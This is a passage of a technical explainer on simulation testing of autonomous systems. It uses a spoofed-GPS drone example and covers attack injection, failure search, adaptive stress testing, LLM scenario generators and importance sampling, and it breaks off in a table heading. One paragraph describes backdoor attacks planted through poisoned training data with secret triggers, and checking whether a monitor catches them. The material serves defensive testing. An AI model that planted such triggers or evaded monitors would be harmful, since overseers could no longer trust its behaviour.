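The range should come from what the opponent can do, so its upper limit is 5 m/s even though the alarm should catch everything above 0.8 m/s. Cutting the range at 0.8 m/s would assume that the alarm works, which the test is supposed to check.

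A wide range spaces the grid values further apart and changes the share of runs that fail. Ten evenly spaced values for each parameter give 10,000 combinations before the team removes the impossible ones. Running all 10,000 would take less than three hours at one run per second, but only one of the ten drift rates, 0.56 m/s, would fall in the failure band. For a 30-second attack in still air, raising the upper limit on drift rate from 2 to 5 m/s lowers the share of failing runs from 23% to about 9%, although the drone is the same.

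Scenario languages let teams write all this in a form a program can read. Scenic is a probabilistic programming language, in which a variable can stand for a range of values. The line `drift = Range(0, 5)` makes the program draw a new drift rate for each scenario. OpenSCENARIO, a standard from the car industry, describes behaviour as a storyboard of triggers and actions, such as "when 40 seconds have passed, start the attack". A drone team would probably have to define its own spoofing action.

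Dahmen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that Scenic was aimed at static surroundings and that OpenSCENARIO had no built-in way to vary parameters, so they wrote their abstract scenarios in OpenSCENARIO and added their own software to handle parameter ranges. Both languages change between versions, so a team should check whether these limits still apply before building the same workaround.

### Where the attack enters the simulation

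Testers can inject a simulated attack at the physical signal, at the sensor's output, or at the output of the perception module, which turns sensor readings into an estimate of the surroundings and the system's own position. In the drone, this module combines the satellite and camera positions into one estimate. We assume it also contains the alarm.

To inject spoofing at the physical signal, the team models the false radio waves or feeds them by cable into a real receiver. Only this kind of test can show whether the receiver would accept the false signal. It also takes the most work and time, because the team needs a model of the transmitter, the antennas and the terrain, and a test with a real receiver runs no faster than real time. Mistakes in the signal model can also be hard to spot. For example, if the simulated transmitter is too weak, the receiver will look resistant to spoofing.

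Injection at the sensor's output takes far fewer resources. After *t* seconds of attack, the program adds *d* × *t* metres to the satellite position that the receiver reports. The team can run this thousands of times, but must assume that the opponent has already fooled the receiver. The test therefore skips any defence inside the receiver, such as a check for a sudden change in signal strength, and the team may spend money repairing a failure that could never happen.

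The team can inject the attack at the perception module's output by replacing the final position estimate with a false one. This makes the simulation faster still, because the team no longer has to generate camera pictures or run the vision network. But the false estimate bypasses the alarm. At *d* = 1.0 m/s, the simulated drone would hit the line after 15 seconds, whereas the complete drone rejects the satellite signal and passes. For a 30-second attack, about 93% of drift rates between 0 and 5 m/s would appear to cause a failure, instead of 9%. An attack should therefore enter before every defence that the team wants to test.

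Injecting errors after perception is still useful for other questions. A team can find out how wrong the distance estimate has to be before it causes problems for the flight controller, even if the vision network isn't finished. The team can also test defences against backdoor attacks, in which someone poisons the training data so that the model misbehaves when a secret trigger, such as a particular symbol, appears in its input. The National Academies consider it intractable to test every possible trigger. They suggest that testers instead make the model fail as if an opponent had triggered a backdoor, and check whether a separate monitor detects the failure.

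### What the simulator has to represent

The simulator needs different details for each type of attack. The effect of jamming depends on how strong the interference is at the receiver compared with the real signal. In open space, interference from a jammer ten times farther away is a hundred times weaker, so the simulator needs the distance and direction to the jammer as well as its power. Hills and the drone's own body may block some of the interference. A common shortcut is to delete the satellite position for, say, 20 seconds. This shows what the drone does without a position, but it leaves out the period just before the loss, when the receiver may still report badly wrong positions.

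For spoofing, the model must include the path of the false position and the moment the receiver switches to the false signal. The four-parameter scenario leaves out the jump that a real spoofer causes at that moment, and that jump might trigger the alarm immediately.

Printed patches are patterns that make a vision model give the wrong output. In one experiment that NIST describes, researchers made a model misclassify road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Fooling an object detector is harder, because the patch has to work at different sizes, distances and angles, in different lighting, and despite the camera's limitations. If the team places the patch in the simulated scene, as paint on a pylon, the simulator can reproduce these variations as the drone moves, but this requires realistic images and a lot of computing. Pasting the patch into the camera picture takes less computing,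 but unless the program adjusts it for perspective and light, the patch may work in the simulator and fail outdoors.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded evaluations of this kind in its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which developed defences for learned models. Armory, the programme's open-source test software, included street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA in which an attack could replace a marked area of the image with a patch. The evaluators had recorded the scenes beforehand, so a detector's mistake did not change the next frame. Such a test can compare defences under identical attacks but can't show whether a car would have crashed.

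Opponents can also attack the sensor itself. MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures*, an entry in a database of defensive techniques, lists laser pointers and light bulbs as tools for disrupting sensors, alongside printed patches, disguises and decoys. Opponents can attack lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, more precisely by sending it pulses that make it record points where there is no object. The simulator has to limit how many false points the opponent can create, where they can appear and how accurately the opponent can time the pulses. If testers add points to the lidar's output without these limits, they may create a perfect false wall that no real equipment could produce.

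A lost radio link affects messages rather than sensor readings, so the simulator has to represent delayed and missing messages, how long the loss lasts, and how the drone responds, such as by hovering or flying home. A simple switch between "connected" and "lost" leaves out a link that still works but delivers commands several seconds late, so that the drone carries out a command that no longer fits its position.

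### Failures that nobody put on the list

All these steps rely on people listing what they can imagine, which tends to uncover only the failures they expected. The people who choose the scenarios may also share the designers' blind spots. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA presentation, warn that engineering scenarios by hand can violate the principles of independent verification and validation. The National Academies are similarly concerned that researchers design defences against known attacks, and that these defences do not work against novel ones.

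A search algorithm can look for failures that nobody has described. Lipkis and Agogino used one to test a collision-avoidance system for small uncrewed aircraft. Without a list of dangerous encounters, the algorithm chose the pilots' commands (turning rate, vertical rate and forward acceleration) and learned to bring two aircraft within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. It succeeded in 97% of attempts, though that figure measures how well the search worked, not the danger in ordinary flight.

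A search can do the same within the drone's four ranges, and might find the failure band that a coarse grid missed. It can also go beyond the original scenario if the team lets it vary more. It could change the drift rate every second, so that a 30-second attack has 30 numbers to set instead of one. It could also combine attacks that were listed separately. A drift of 1.0 m/s is harmless by itself because the drone switches to its camera, and a light shining into the camera may be harmless while the satellite signal is still good. Together they might bring the drone down, and an opponent could set off the alarm on purpose to make the drone depend on its camera.

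This answers the objection only in part, because people still choose what the search may vary. Lipkis and Agogino's algorithm could make pilots turn or climb but could not make a sensor fail, because sensor faults were not among its disturbances. If the drone team's simulator has no model of light shining into the camera, no algorithm will find the combined attack, however long it runs. Analysts therefore still have to look for missing variables, and STPA can help because they use it to work out how each command could go wrong before anyone has decided what to simulate.

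## Searching the simulator for failures

Once the drone team has fixed its ranges, an algorithm can search them for failures. The target depends on the team's question, and Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. Falsification finds any disturbances *x* that make the system break its requirement. Most-likely-failure analysis finds the failure-causing *x* with the highest probability *p*(*x*). Failure probability estimation, which takes more than a search, estimates how often the system fails when disturbances follow the distribution *p*(*x*).

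For the drone, finding any drift *d* between 0.33 and 0.8 m/s completes the falsification task. If a faulty receiver causes the drift, and small drifts are more common than large ones, the most likely failure is the smallest drift that still brings the drone too close, just above 0.33 m/s. Wherever larger disturbances are rarer, the most likely failure tends to be a marginal one. A small error in the simulator could turn a marginal failure into a pass, so the team should also keep some failures from further inside the range. If a spoofer causes the drift, the team has no trustworthy *p*(*x*) and can only look for failures within the limits it has set for the opponent.

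### Scoring a run

If the simulator only reports "pass" or "fail", a search has no guidance until it finds a failure by chance. Most searches therefore use a score that shows how close each run came to failing. A common choice is the robustness value, which measures the margin by which a run met a requirement and is negative if the run broke it.

Engineers first write the requirement in a formal language such as signal temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The drone's requirement is "always, the distance to the line is at least 5 m". For an "always" requirement, the robustness value is the smallest margin at any moment of the run:

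ρ = min over *t* of (distance at time *t* − 5)

For a 30-second attack in still air, the values are:

| Drift *d* (m/s) | Closest distance (m) | Robustness value ρ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 0.5 | 15 − 30*d* | 10 − 30*d* |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0 (contact) | −5 |
| above 0.8 | about 15 | 10 |

At *d* = 0.2 the robustness value is 4, and at *d* = 0.3 it is 1. A search that starts there and keeps moving towards lower robustness will soon reach the failure band. A search that starts at *d* = 3 gets a value of 10 there and at 2.9 and 3.1. The value is 10 everywhere from 0.8 to 5, which is 84% of the range, so an algorithm that relies on the local slope has no direction to follow and stays where it is. It could make 500 runs without finding a failure, which would give the team no more reason to trust the drone.

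Random sampling does better here, and with only one number to choose, a more sophisticated search is unnecessary. The failure band covers 9.3% of the range from 0 to 5, so finding the first failure takes about 11 runs on average, and 31 runs give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

This changes if the drift can take a new value every second. Suppose the program draws each value at random from 0 to 5 m/s, and the alarm judges each second separately. For the drone to lose 10 m before the alarm goes off, the drift must stay at or below 0.8 m/s for at least the first 13 seconds of the attack. The chance of that is 0.16¹³, or less than one in 20 billion. The failures are as easy to cause as before, since a constant 0.6 m/s still works, but random sampling will practically never find one.

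A team can also reshape the score, for example by adding the amount by which the drift exceeds the alarm's threshold, so that *d* = 3 scores 12.2 and *d* = 2 scores 11.2. The search can then follow the falling score down to *d* = 0.8, where the failures begin. But the engineers can only do this because they know about the threshold, and a score built around expected weaknesses can steer the search away from unexpected ones.

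Requirements with several parts cause a further problem, because variables with large values dominate the robustness value. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time. If they are 3,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the margins are 2,500 and 50 feet. Either margin is enough for safety, so the robustness value is the larger, 2,500. If the search then brings both aircraft to the same altitude, the robustness value doesn't change, although they are much closer to a collision. Engineers can scale each variable by its range, but they may not know the range in advance.

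### Choosing whole scenarios

Evolutionary search imitates natural selection. The program starts with a population of, say, 100 random scenarios, simulates them and ranks them by robustness value. It selects low-scoring scenarios as parents, combines pairs into new scenarios (crossover) and slightly changes some of the new scenarios' parameter values (mutation). Then it simulates the new scenarios and repeats the cycle until the budget runs out. OpenSBT, an open-source framework for testing driving systems, provides algorithms of this kind, so a team mainly has to connect its simulator and define the parameters and the score.

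Crossover can combine two attacks that the drone passes into one that it fails. In still air, a drift of 0.3 m/s for 30 seconds moves the drone 9 m and gives a robustness value of 1. A drift of 0.25 m/s for 38 seconds moves it 9.5 m and gives 0.5. Both runs pass. If crossover takes the drift from the first attack and the duration from the second, the drone moves 11.4 m and fails with a robustness value of −1.4.

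Flat stretches are less of a problem for a population than for a single starting point, because some members will probably land elsewhere. But the scenarios that succeed first have the most descendants, so after a few generations most of the population may be near-copies of one failure.

Bayesian optimisation suits simulators so slow that the team can complete only tens or hundreds of runs. After each run, the algorithm fits a surrogate model, a fast statistical model that predicts the score of every untried scenario, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The algorithm then simulates a scenario with a low predicted score and high uncertainty.

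Suppose the drone team has tried drifts of 0, 1, 3 and 5 m/s and got a score of 10 each time. The surrogate's predictions are about 10 everywhere and least certain in the middle of the widest gaps, so the algorithm tries 2 and 4. The remaining gaps are equally wide, so it tries their midpoints, including 0.5, where the drone hits the line. In this idealised case the search needs at most 11 runs, about as many as random sampling needs on average. Its advantage over random sampling grows when there are several parameters and the score changes smoothly.

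The surrogate's smoothness is also a weakness, because it can misplace the edge of a failure band where the real score jumps. A straight line between a score of −5 at 0.5 m/s and a score of 10 at 1.0 m/s crosses zero at 0.67 m/s, but the real score jumps at 0.8 m/s. A team that relied on the surrogate to locate the edge would miss more than a quarter of the band, so it should run the simulator on both sides of any edge that matters.

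### Adaptive stress testing

These methods usually fix the whole scenario before the run starts. Adaptive stress testing instead chooses disturbances at each time step during the run, which suits failures that build up through a sequence of events. It treats the test as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward.

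Lipkis and Agogino describe the state as that of the simulation, such as the positions and speeds of all aircraft. The action is the choice of disturbances for the next step, such as a gust or a sensor error. The system under test reacts as it normally would, and the agent receives one of three rewards.

| Situation | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| The run continues | log *p*(*x* \| *s*), the log-probability of the chosen disturbance *x* in state *s* |
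| The system fails | A fixed bonus |
| The run ends without a failure | Minus the closest distance to failure during the run |

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the sequence. The agent gets the most reward by causing a failure with disturbances that are as likely as possible.

Suppose the drone has a faulty receiver whose false drift takes a new value every second. The drift is 0 m/s with probability 0.9, 0.4 m/s with probability 0.09 and 0.8 m/s with probability 0.01. Even the fastest drift does not trigger the alarm. At 0.4 m/s the drone needs 26 seconds to come within 5 m of the line, and the log-probabilities add up to 26 × ln 0.09, or about −62.6. At 0.8 m/s it needs 13 seconds, and they add up to 13 × ln 0.01, or about −59.9. The agent does better with the faster drift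 because, although each second of it is nine times less likely, it takes half as many seconds.

The bonus has to be large enough that causing a failure scores higher than doing nothing. If the agent leaves the drone alone for 30 seconds, it scores 30 × ln 0.9, or −3.2, and another −10 for missing a failure by 10 m, for a total of −13.2. With a bonus below about 47, every possible failure scores lower than that, so the agent learns to leave the drone alone, and a team could easily mistake the lack of failures for evidence that the drone is safe.

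The original solver was Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree. In each iteration it follows promising branches from the start of the run, adds a disturbance it has not tried at that point, simulates the rest of the run and uses the final score to update every branch on the path. At each fork it picks the branch with the highest value of

*Q* + *C* √(ln *N* / *n*)

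where *Q* is the branch's average score so far, *N* is the number of visits to the fork, *n* is the number of visits to the branch and *C* is a constant that the team sets. The second term is large for branches with few visits, so the algorithm keeps returning to options it has neglected.

Tree search can work without access to the simulator's state if the testers control its random seeds, because they can then choose a disturbance by choosing a seed. But the resulting tree applies to only one starting situation. Deep reinforcement learning avoids this limitation by training a neural network that maps any state to a disturbance, but it requires the testers to be able to read the state.

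Testers first used the method on aircraft. Li, Deng and Sun (2026), in *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search*, credit Lee and colleagues with the early work, which applied tree search to airborne collision avoidance. In the same line of research, Lipkis and Agogino tested the collision-avoidance system ACAS sXu. They limited the simulated aircraft to an acceleration of half of *g* and had the pilots follow the system's advice after one second, so the search could not produce failures simply by having them ignore it. The study is weak evidence about learned models because ACAS sXu looks up its advice in a large table that its developers computed in advance.

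Lipkis and Agogino warn that the probabilities adaptive stress testing attaches to failures are easy to misread. In the faulty-receiver example, a sequence with 13 seconds of drift at 0.8 m/s has a probability of 0.01¹³, or one in 10²⁶. But those 13 seconds can be spread over a 30-second flight in nearly 120 million ways, all of which end in failure, and many mixtures with the slower drift fail as well. The probability of one sequence therefore can't be used as the probability of the failure.

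Li and colleagues used a recent version of the tree search and included plausibility in the score. They imported four accident-prone areas of Hong Kong into SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, and had the search control one vehicle's steering and acceleration while the others followed a standard car-following model. The reward combined a bonus for new kinds of collision with penalties for harsh or unnatural driving. The search caused a collision in 85% of attempts, against 75.6% without the penalties, and found more distinct collision paths per run (428 against 381). With the penalties, the vehicle mostly caused crashes by braking hard, as real drivers do, instead of swerving or accelerating into others. In this experiment, penalising implausible driving did not reduce the number of failures found. But the vehicles under test followed simple formulas, and a learned driving model might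 react differently.

### Generators that learn from traffic

A search also needs realistic surroundings. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) reports that popular simulators such as SUMO and CARLA typically move other vehicles by simple rules or replay recorded journeys. A replayed car doesn't brake when the car under test pulls out in front of it, so some collisions happen only because the simulated traffic is unrealistic. Researchers have turned to models that learn from recorded traffic, which they then steer towards dangerous situations.

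*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a plausible set of vehicle paths remains. At each step, the method adds a push towards a collision and applies a penalty that grows with the square of the push. Summed over all steps, the penalty equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the pushed and the normal traffic. The same push incurs a smaller penalty at steps with a lot of noise, because chance could have produced the same movement. The method pushes only a few vehicles, selected by how often they nearly collide with others.

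They tested the method in a closed-loop traffic simulator with scenes from two collections of real driving data, nuScenes and nuPlan. On nuScenes it caused collisions in 60.3% of runs, compared with 51.3% for STRIVE, the strongest of five baselines. Their realism score, which compares the simulated vehicles' motion with real data, was 0.74 for the new method and 0.61 for STRIVE. Another baseline, CTG, was more realistic at 0.80 but caused collisions in only 1.2% of runs. On nuPlan the new method caused collisions in 78.6% of runs, compared with 57.1% for the one baseline they tested there.

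A further experiment shows how much of a collision rate can come from bad driving by the other vehicles. When Guo and colleagues steered the simulation only towards collisions, 87.9% of runs ended in one. When they also steered it towards physically possible and lawful driving, the figure fell to 51.4%, and the share of runs in which a vehicle left the road fell from 1.44% to 0.10%. The realism score rose only from 0.73 to 0.75. This score compares overall motion statistics, so it can miss a single absurd manoeuvre.

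The same study compared three driving systems. Two follow hand-written rules or formulas and crashed in 51.4% of runs. The third, BITS, is partly learned and crashed in 25.7%. But BITS hit other vehicles at an average relative speed of 19.7 m/s, compared with about 2 m/s for the other two. A team that only counted collisions would pick BITS as the safest and miss that its crashes were far more violent.

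### Searching over behaviour and starting conditions

An opponent's behaviour may only be dangerous under certain starting conditions. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches over behaviour first and then over starting conditions. It uses reinforcement learning to train an adversarial car to make the car under test crash by changing lanes, speeding up and slowing down. An evolutionary search then replays the recorded manoeuvres from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, while the car under test reacts afresh each time. Each candidate in the evolutionary search consists of 11 numbers, one of which selects the recording.

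The experiments tested two learned controllers in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator, on a two-lane road with one adversarial car. Each method was allowed 4,000 tests, of which Dynasto used 3,000 for training and 1,000 for starting conditions. Humeniuk and colleagues report 60% to 70% more valid failures than with reinforcement learning alone, though they also give a figure of about 78% for the second controller. Random search did worst, and an evolutionary search over fixed manoeuvres did better than random search but worse than the learned adversary.

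They also tried optimising behaviour and starting conditions at the same time. For the first controller, optimising one after the other found 11.4% more failures. For the second, simultaneous optimisation gave no significant gain over reinforcement learning alone. The simultaneous search was less stable, probably because each half kept changing the problem for the other.

A drone team could divide the work in the same way. It could train an attacker that varies the false drift from second to second, then replay the best attacks from other distances, in other winds and at other points of the inspection. Replaying takes little compute because it needs no further training, but a recorded attack doesn't react to the drone, so some attacks that would work with a small adjustment will fail.

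### Language models that write scenarios

Language models can write scenarios directly. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two of them in its search loop. A small model, the Student, writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario specifies the speeds and positions of two adversarial cars, relative to the car under test, for six ten-second periods. A program checks the format, and the CARLA simulator runs the scenarios. When the collision rate or the time to collision stops improving, a stronger model, the Teacher, writes advice for the next batch.

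The main system under test was CARLA's built-in autopilot, driving on a highway-like map at the 60 mph speed limit and at 20% below it. On average across the two speeds, 90.8% of the scenarios caused a collision, compared with 79.1% for PAFOT, an evolutionary search over the same grid of positions, and 64.0% for ChatScene, in which a language model writes scenarios without feedback from the simulator. PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour (179 against 136), but its results varied much more between runs.

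The evidence for the Teacher is weak. At the higher speed, scenarios that the Student wrote without advice caused collisions 92.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for those written with advice. Ghazal and colleagues point out that the advised scenarios produced 77% of all collisions, but they also made up 78% of all scenarios. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Teacher, which only steps in when progress has stalled, but the results still give a team no reason to expect more collisions from adding a second model. The study reports neither running time nor the cost of the language models, so it also can't show that the method is faster or cheaper than an evolutionary search.

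An autopilot that crashes in nine out of ten scenarios is also a poor target for comparing search methods. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) warn in *SPHINX* that when the system under test is weak, almost every scenario becomes a failure and the score carries little information. A fairer comparison would use a system that rarely crashes under the simplest search.

### Plausible and avoidable failures

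A search can cause a failure in any way its rules allow. In traffic, the easiest way is often to drive another car into the one under test, which shows nothing about the tested car's software. The methods above penalise this, but a large enough bonus for a collision can outweigh the penalty. A fixed rule that discards invalid failures is stricter because no bonus can override it.

Humeniuk and colleagues use such rules. They discard a collision if the adversarial car cut in or braked without leaving a safe distance, or if it accelerated into the other car from behind. When both cars can brake equally hard, their safe distance is

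(*v*f² − *v*l²) / 2*a* + *v*f τ + 5 m

where *v*f and *v*l are the speeds of the following and leading cars, *a* is the braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and τ is a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If both cars drive at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the safe distance is only 10 m. With a reaction time of one second it would be 30 m, and a cut-in at 20 m would no longer count against the controller. The number of valid failures therefore depends on a figure that the testers choose, and they should report it with the result.

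Ghazal and colleagues instead ask whether the car under test could have avoided the collision. They call a collision avoidable if, at some moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had at least 5 m of space to the side or more clear road ahead than it needed to stop.

| Method | Collisions per 100 scenarios, 60 mph | Avoidable ones | Collisions per 100 scenarios, 48 mph | Avoidable ones |
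| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teach-to-Crash | 91 | 37 | 90 | 73 |
| PAFOT | 78 | 24 | 81 | 25 |
| ChatScene | 52 | 12 | 76 | 59 |

By this test, well over half of the collisions each method found at 60 mph were unavoidable. At 48 mph, ChatScene overtook PAFOT by a wide margin.

The two-second window may explain part of the jump. A car that drives into a stationary vehicle at 60 mph without braking is 54 m away two seconds before the impact, and by the study's formula it needs 57 m to stop. The test labels this crash unavoidable unless there is room to the side, even if the obstacle had been in view for ten seconds. At 48 mph the car is 43 m away and needs 37 m, so the same mistake counts as avoidable. Ghazal and colleagues describe their measure as a rough proxy with thresholds they chose themselves. A team that wants to catch late reactions should start the window when the danger first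 becomes visible.

Filters for ordinary traffic also need care when the system faces a real opponent, because a penalty for unusual behaviour would remove the attacks that the drone team wants to find. The team can keep the penalty for wind and natural sensor errors, but should limit the spoofer only by what its equipment can do. The team should still check whether each failure was avoidable, because if an attack would bring down any drone with the same sensors, better flight software won't help, and the team has to consider other sensors or a narrower operating domain.

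### Many failures or one failure many times

Searches tend to find the same failure repeatedly. Lipkis and Agogino explain that, with enough training, the best results of adaptive stress testing are all small variations of a single failure, because the reward has one maximum and doesn't favour variety. Running the search several times from different starting situations can help, but each run learns from scratch, and several may still end at the same failure.

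Counting failures can mislead a team, because the count depends on which kinds of scenario the search tried most. Suppose a search finds 1,000 failures of the drone, of which 990 come from slow spoofing and 10 from a fast drift combined with a light shining into the camera. The engineers lower the alarm's threshold, rerun the 1,000 scenarios and find that 990 now pass. They could report that they have removed 99% of the failures, but they have repaired only one of the two failure modes, and an opponent can still use the other.

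The team therefore has to group failures by cause, and the groups depend heavily on the method. Humeniuk and colleagues describe each crash as a sequence of events, such as "the other car cuts in, then brakes". They count the events they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into another, and group crashes whose sequences need few changes. This reduces about 200 different failures per controller to about 12 groups, including failures to brake and lane changes with too little room.

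Ghazal and colleagues, by contrast, count two collisions as different if the planned positions or speeds of the adversarial cars differ, with speeds sorted into 10 mph bands. By this count, Teach-to-Crash finds about 405 groups per run at the higher speed, out of about 409 collisions, so nearly every collision forms its own group. Changing a planned speed from 29 to 31 mph in one ten-second period is enough to create a new group. The count measures how much the scenarios vary, but not how many weaknesses the autopilot has.

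A search can find more failures without finding more kinds of failure. For Humeniuk and colleagues' second controller, an evolutionary search over starting conditions found 31% more failures than random starting conditions did, but the failures fell into only slightly more groups, and that difference was not statistically significant. A team that mainly wants to discover new failure modes might do nearly as well by choosing starting conditions at random.

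Do and colleagues attribute the problem to the score itself. A collision can happen because the car detected a pedestrian too late or because it steered erratically, and a search that receives only the collision can't distinguish the two. It may also converge on failures caused by a quirk of the simulator. They propose examining which parts of the image influenced the driving model's decision and how uncertain the model was, then having language models diagnose the failure from this evidence and generate new scenarios. This requires access to the model's internals, which a team that buys its vision network from a supplier may not have. The language model's diagnosis can also be wrong, so the team should test it by changing the suspected cause and running the scenario again.

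The drone team has a simpler option that works with a black box. After finding the slow-spoofing failure, it can exclude constant drifts between 0.33 and 0.8 m/s and search again, or repair the alarm and repeat the search on the new software. Repairing first is better where time allows, because an exclusion may also hide a different failure in the same range, such as the vision network misjudging the distance while the drone is drifting.

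## Estimating how often the system fails

The share of runs that fail in a search depends heavily on how the search chooses them. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The software was the same in every run, but the source of the noise varied. The truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs when the noise followed its assumed distribution. It crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs when adaptive stress testing chose the noise, and in 3.1% of another 300 when the noise came from a diffusion model trained to produce varied failures.

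In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car turning left across the paths of four others, and used four methods to choose the other drivers' behaviour. The car crashed in 0.11%, 0.27%, 3.3% and 22.2% of runs under the four methods. Only the 0.11% figure estimates the probability of failure, because only that method sampled the drivers' behaviour using the probabilities in the traffic model. The estimate's accuracy depends on those probabilities, which the researchers chose themselves because they had no driving data.

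### Correcting for the search

Importance sampling turns the results of a biased search into an estimate of the failure probability. The team draws disturbances from a proposal distribution *q*(*x*) that makes failures common, then multiplies each failure by a weight that undoes the bias:

P̂ = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *I*(*x*ᵢ), with *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *p*(*x*) is the distribution of disturbances in service, and *I*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it passes. If the search makes a disturbance 1,000 times more common than it is in service, each failure that disturbance causes counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average because the search draws *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and *q*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*). For this to hold, *q*(*x*) must be above zero wherever a failure can occur.

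The team also has to know *q*(*x*) for every run. An evolutionary search doesn't normally provide it, because each scenario depends on earlier ones in a complicated way. A team that has only the failures from such a search can't work out the weights afterwards and needs a new set of runs.

### A worked example

Suppose nobody attacks the example drone, but a strong gust can still push it too close to the line. Each flight's strongest gust towards the line follows a normal distribution, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The drone fails when that gust exceeds 4. These figures are again invented. They give a failure probability of about 0.0000317, or 3.2 in 100,000.

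The team wants a relative standard error of 10%, meaning that the estimate typically misses the true value by about a tenth. With plain sampling from *p*(*x*) and a failure probability *P*, the relative standard error is about 1/√(*nP*). Setting this to 0.1 gives

*n* = 100/*P* = 100/0.0000317 ≈ 3.2 million runs,

which is the number needed to see about 100 failures.

Now the team draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4, with the same standard deviation. The weight is

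*w*(*x*) = exp(−*x*²/2) / exp(−(*x* − 4)²/2) = exp(8 − 4*x*)

Half of the runs fail. A failure at a gust of 4 counts as 0.00034, and one at a gust of 5 as 0.000006. To find out how much the estimate varies, we need the average squared weight of a failure, counting passes as zero:

∫ *p*(*x*)²/*q*(*x*) d*x* from 4 upwards = e¹⁶ × P(*Z* > 8) ≈ 5.53 × 10⁻⁹

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. Subtracting *P*², about 1.00 × 10⁻⁹, leaves a variance of 4.53 × 10⁻⁹ per run, or about 4.5 times *P*². The relative standard error is therefore √(4.5/*n*), which reaches 10% after about 450 runs. At one run a second, that takes seven and a half minutes instead of five weeks.

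The 10% covers only sampling error. If real gusts vary 10% more than the model assumes, the failure probability is about 14 in 100,000, more than four times the estimate, and extra runs will not reveal the difference. Rare failures depend on the extremes of *p*(*x*), where the team has the least data.

Warner and colleagues took *p*(*x*) from an accuracy requirement instead of measuring the truck's sensors. They argue that any sensor that meets the requirement should be at least as safe as they estimated in simulation. That is reasonable if smaller errors are always safer, but they aren't for the example drone, which fails at a drift of 0.6 m/s and passes at 1.0 m/s.

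### When the proposal misses a failure region

Suppose the drone has a second weakness. When a gust below −4 blows it away from the line, the controller overcorrects and swings it back too far. The true failure probability is now 6.3 in 100,000. A team that still centres its proposal on 4 has less than one chance in a trillion of drawing such a gust in 450 runs. It will report 3.2 in 100,000, half the true figure, and its calculated standard error will still be about 10%.

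The estimator is still right on average, but that doesn't help the team. A gust of −4 has a weight of e²⁴, or about 26 billion. Only one campaign in several trillion would draw such a gust, and its estimated "probability" would be in the tens of millions.

If the team knows about both regions, it can draw half of its gusts around 4 and half around −4, and about 450 runs are again enough. If it doesn't, a heavy-tailed proposal, which produces extreme values more often, gives it a better chance of finding the second region. In a two-dimensional test problem with three failure regions, *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) found that a thin-tailed proposal missed the third region and gave a biased estimate, while a heavy-tailed one worked better. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) also warns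 that standard methods may fail to adapt when there are several separate failure regions.

### Letting an algorithm choose the proposal

In the gust example we knew to centre the proposal on 4. The cross-entropy method finds such a proposal iteratively. It draws runs from a first guess, keeps, say, the worst tenth, and fits a new proposal to them, using the weights to correct for the proposal it drew them from. It then repeats this with the new proposal. If the first guess is the ordinary gust distribution, the worst tenth of runs have gusts above 1.3, and the centre of the proposal moves to about 1.8. The next two rounds move it to 3.3 and then 4.2, and the team can use that last proposal to estimate the failure probability.

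The method needs a score, such as the robustness value, that shows which passing runs came closest to failure. It can also settle on a single failure region, because each round searches mainly where the previous one found bad runs. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, saw this happen with a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum could fall left or right, but their version of the cross-entropy method learned to push it only one way. Its estimate of the failure probability was 54% too low, much like the drone team's estimate when it missed half the failures.

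The paper's own method makes the proposal depend on the state of the simulation. At each step, a neural network takes the state as input, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs a distribution for the next disturbance. The network learned to push the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so a single proposal covered falls in both directions. A run's weight is the product of the ratios *p*/*q* from all its steps.

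That product makes long runs difficult. If the proposal makes each disturbance twice as likely as in service, the weight is about one in a million after 20 steps and about one in 10⁶⁰ after 200. Small differences at each step multiply into huge differences between runs, and a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the estimate.

Delecki and colleagues compared the methods on four systems, with ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The table shows the average size of the error as a percentage of the failure probability.

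| System | Steps per run | Failures per 100,000 runs | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
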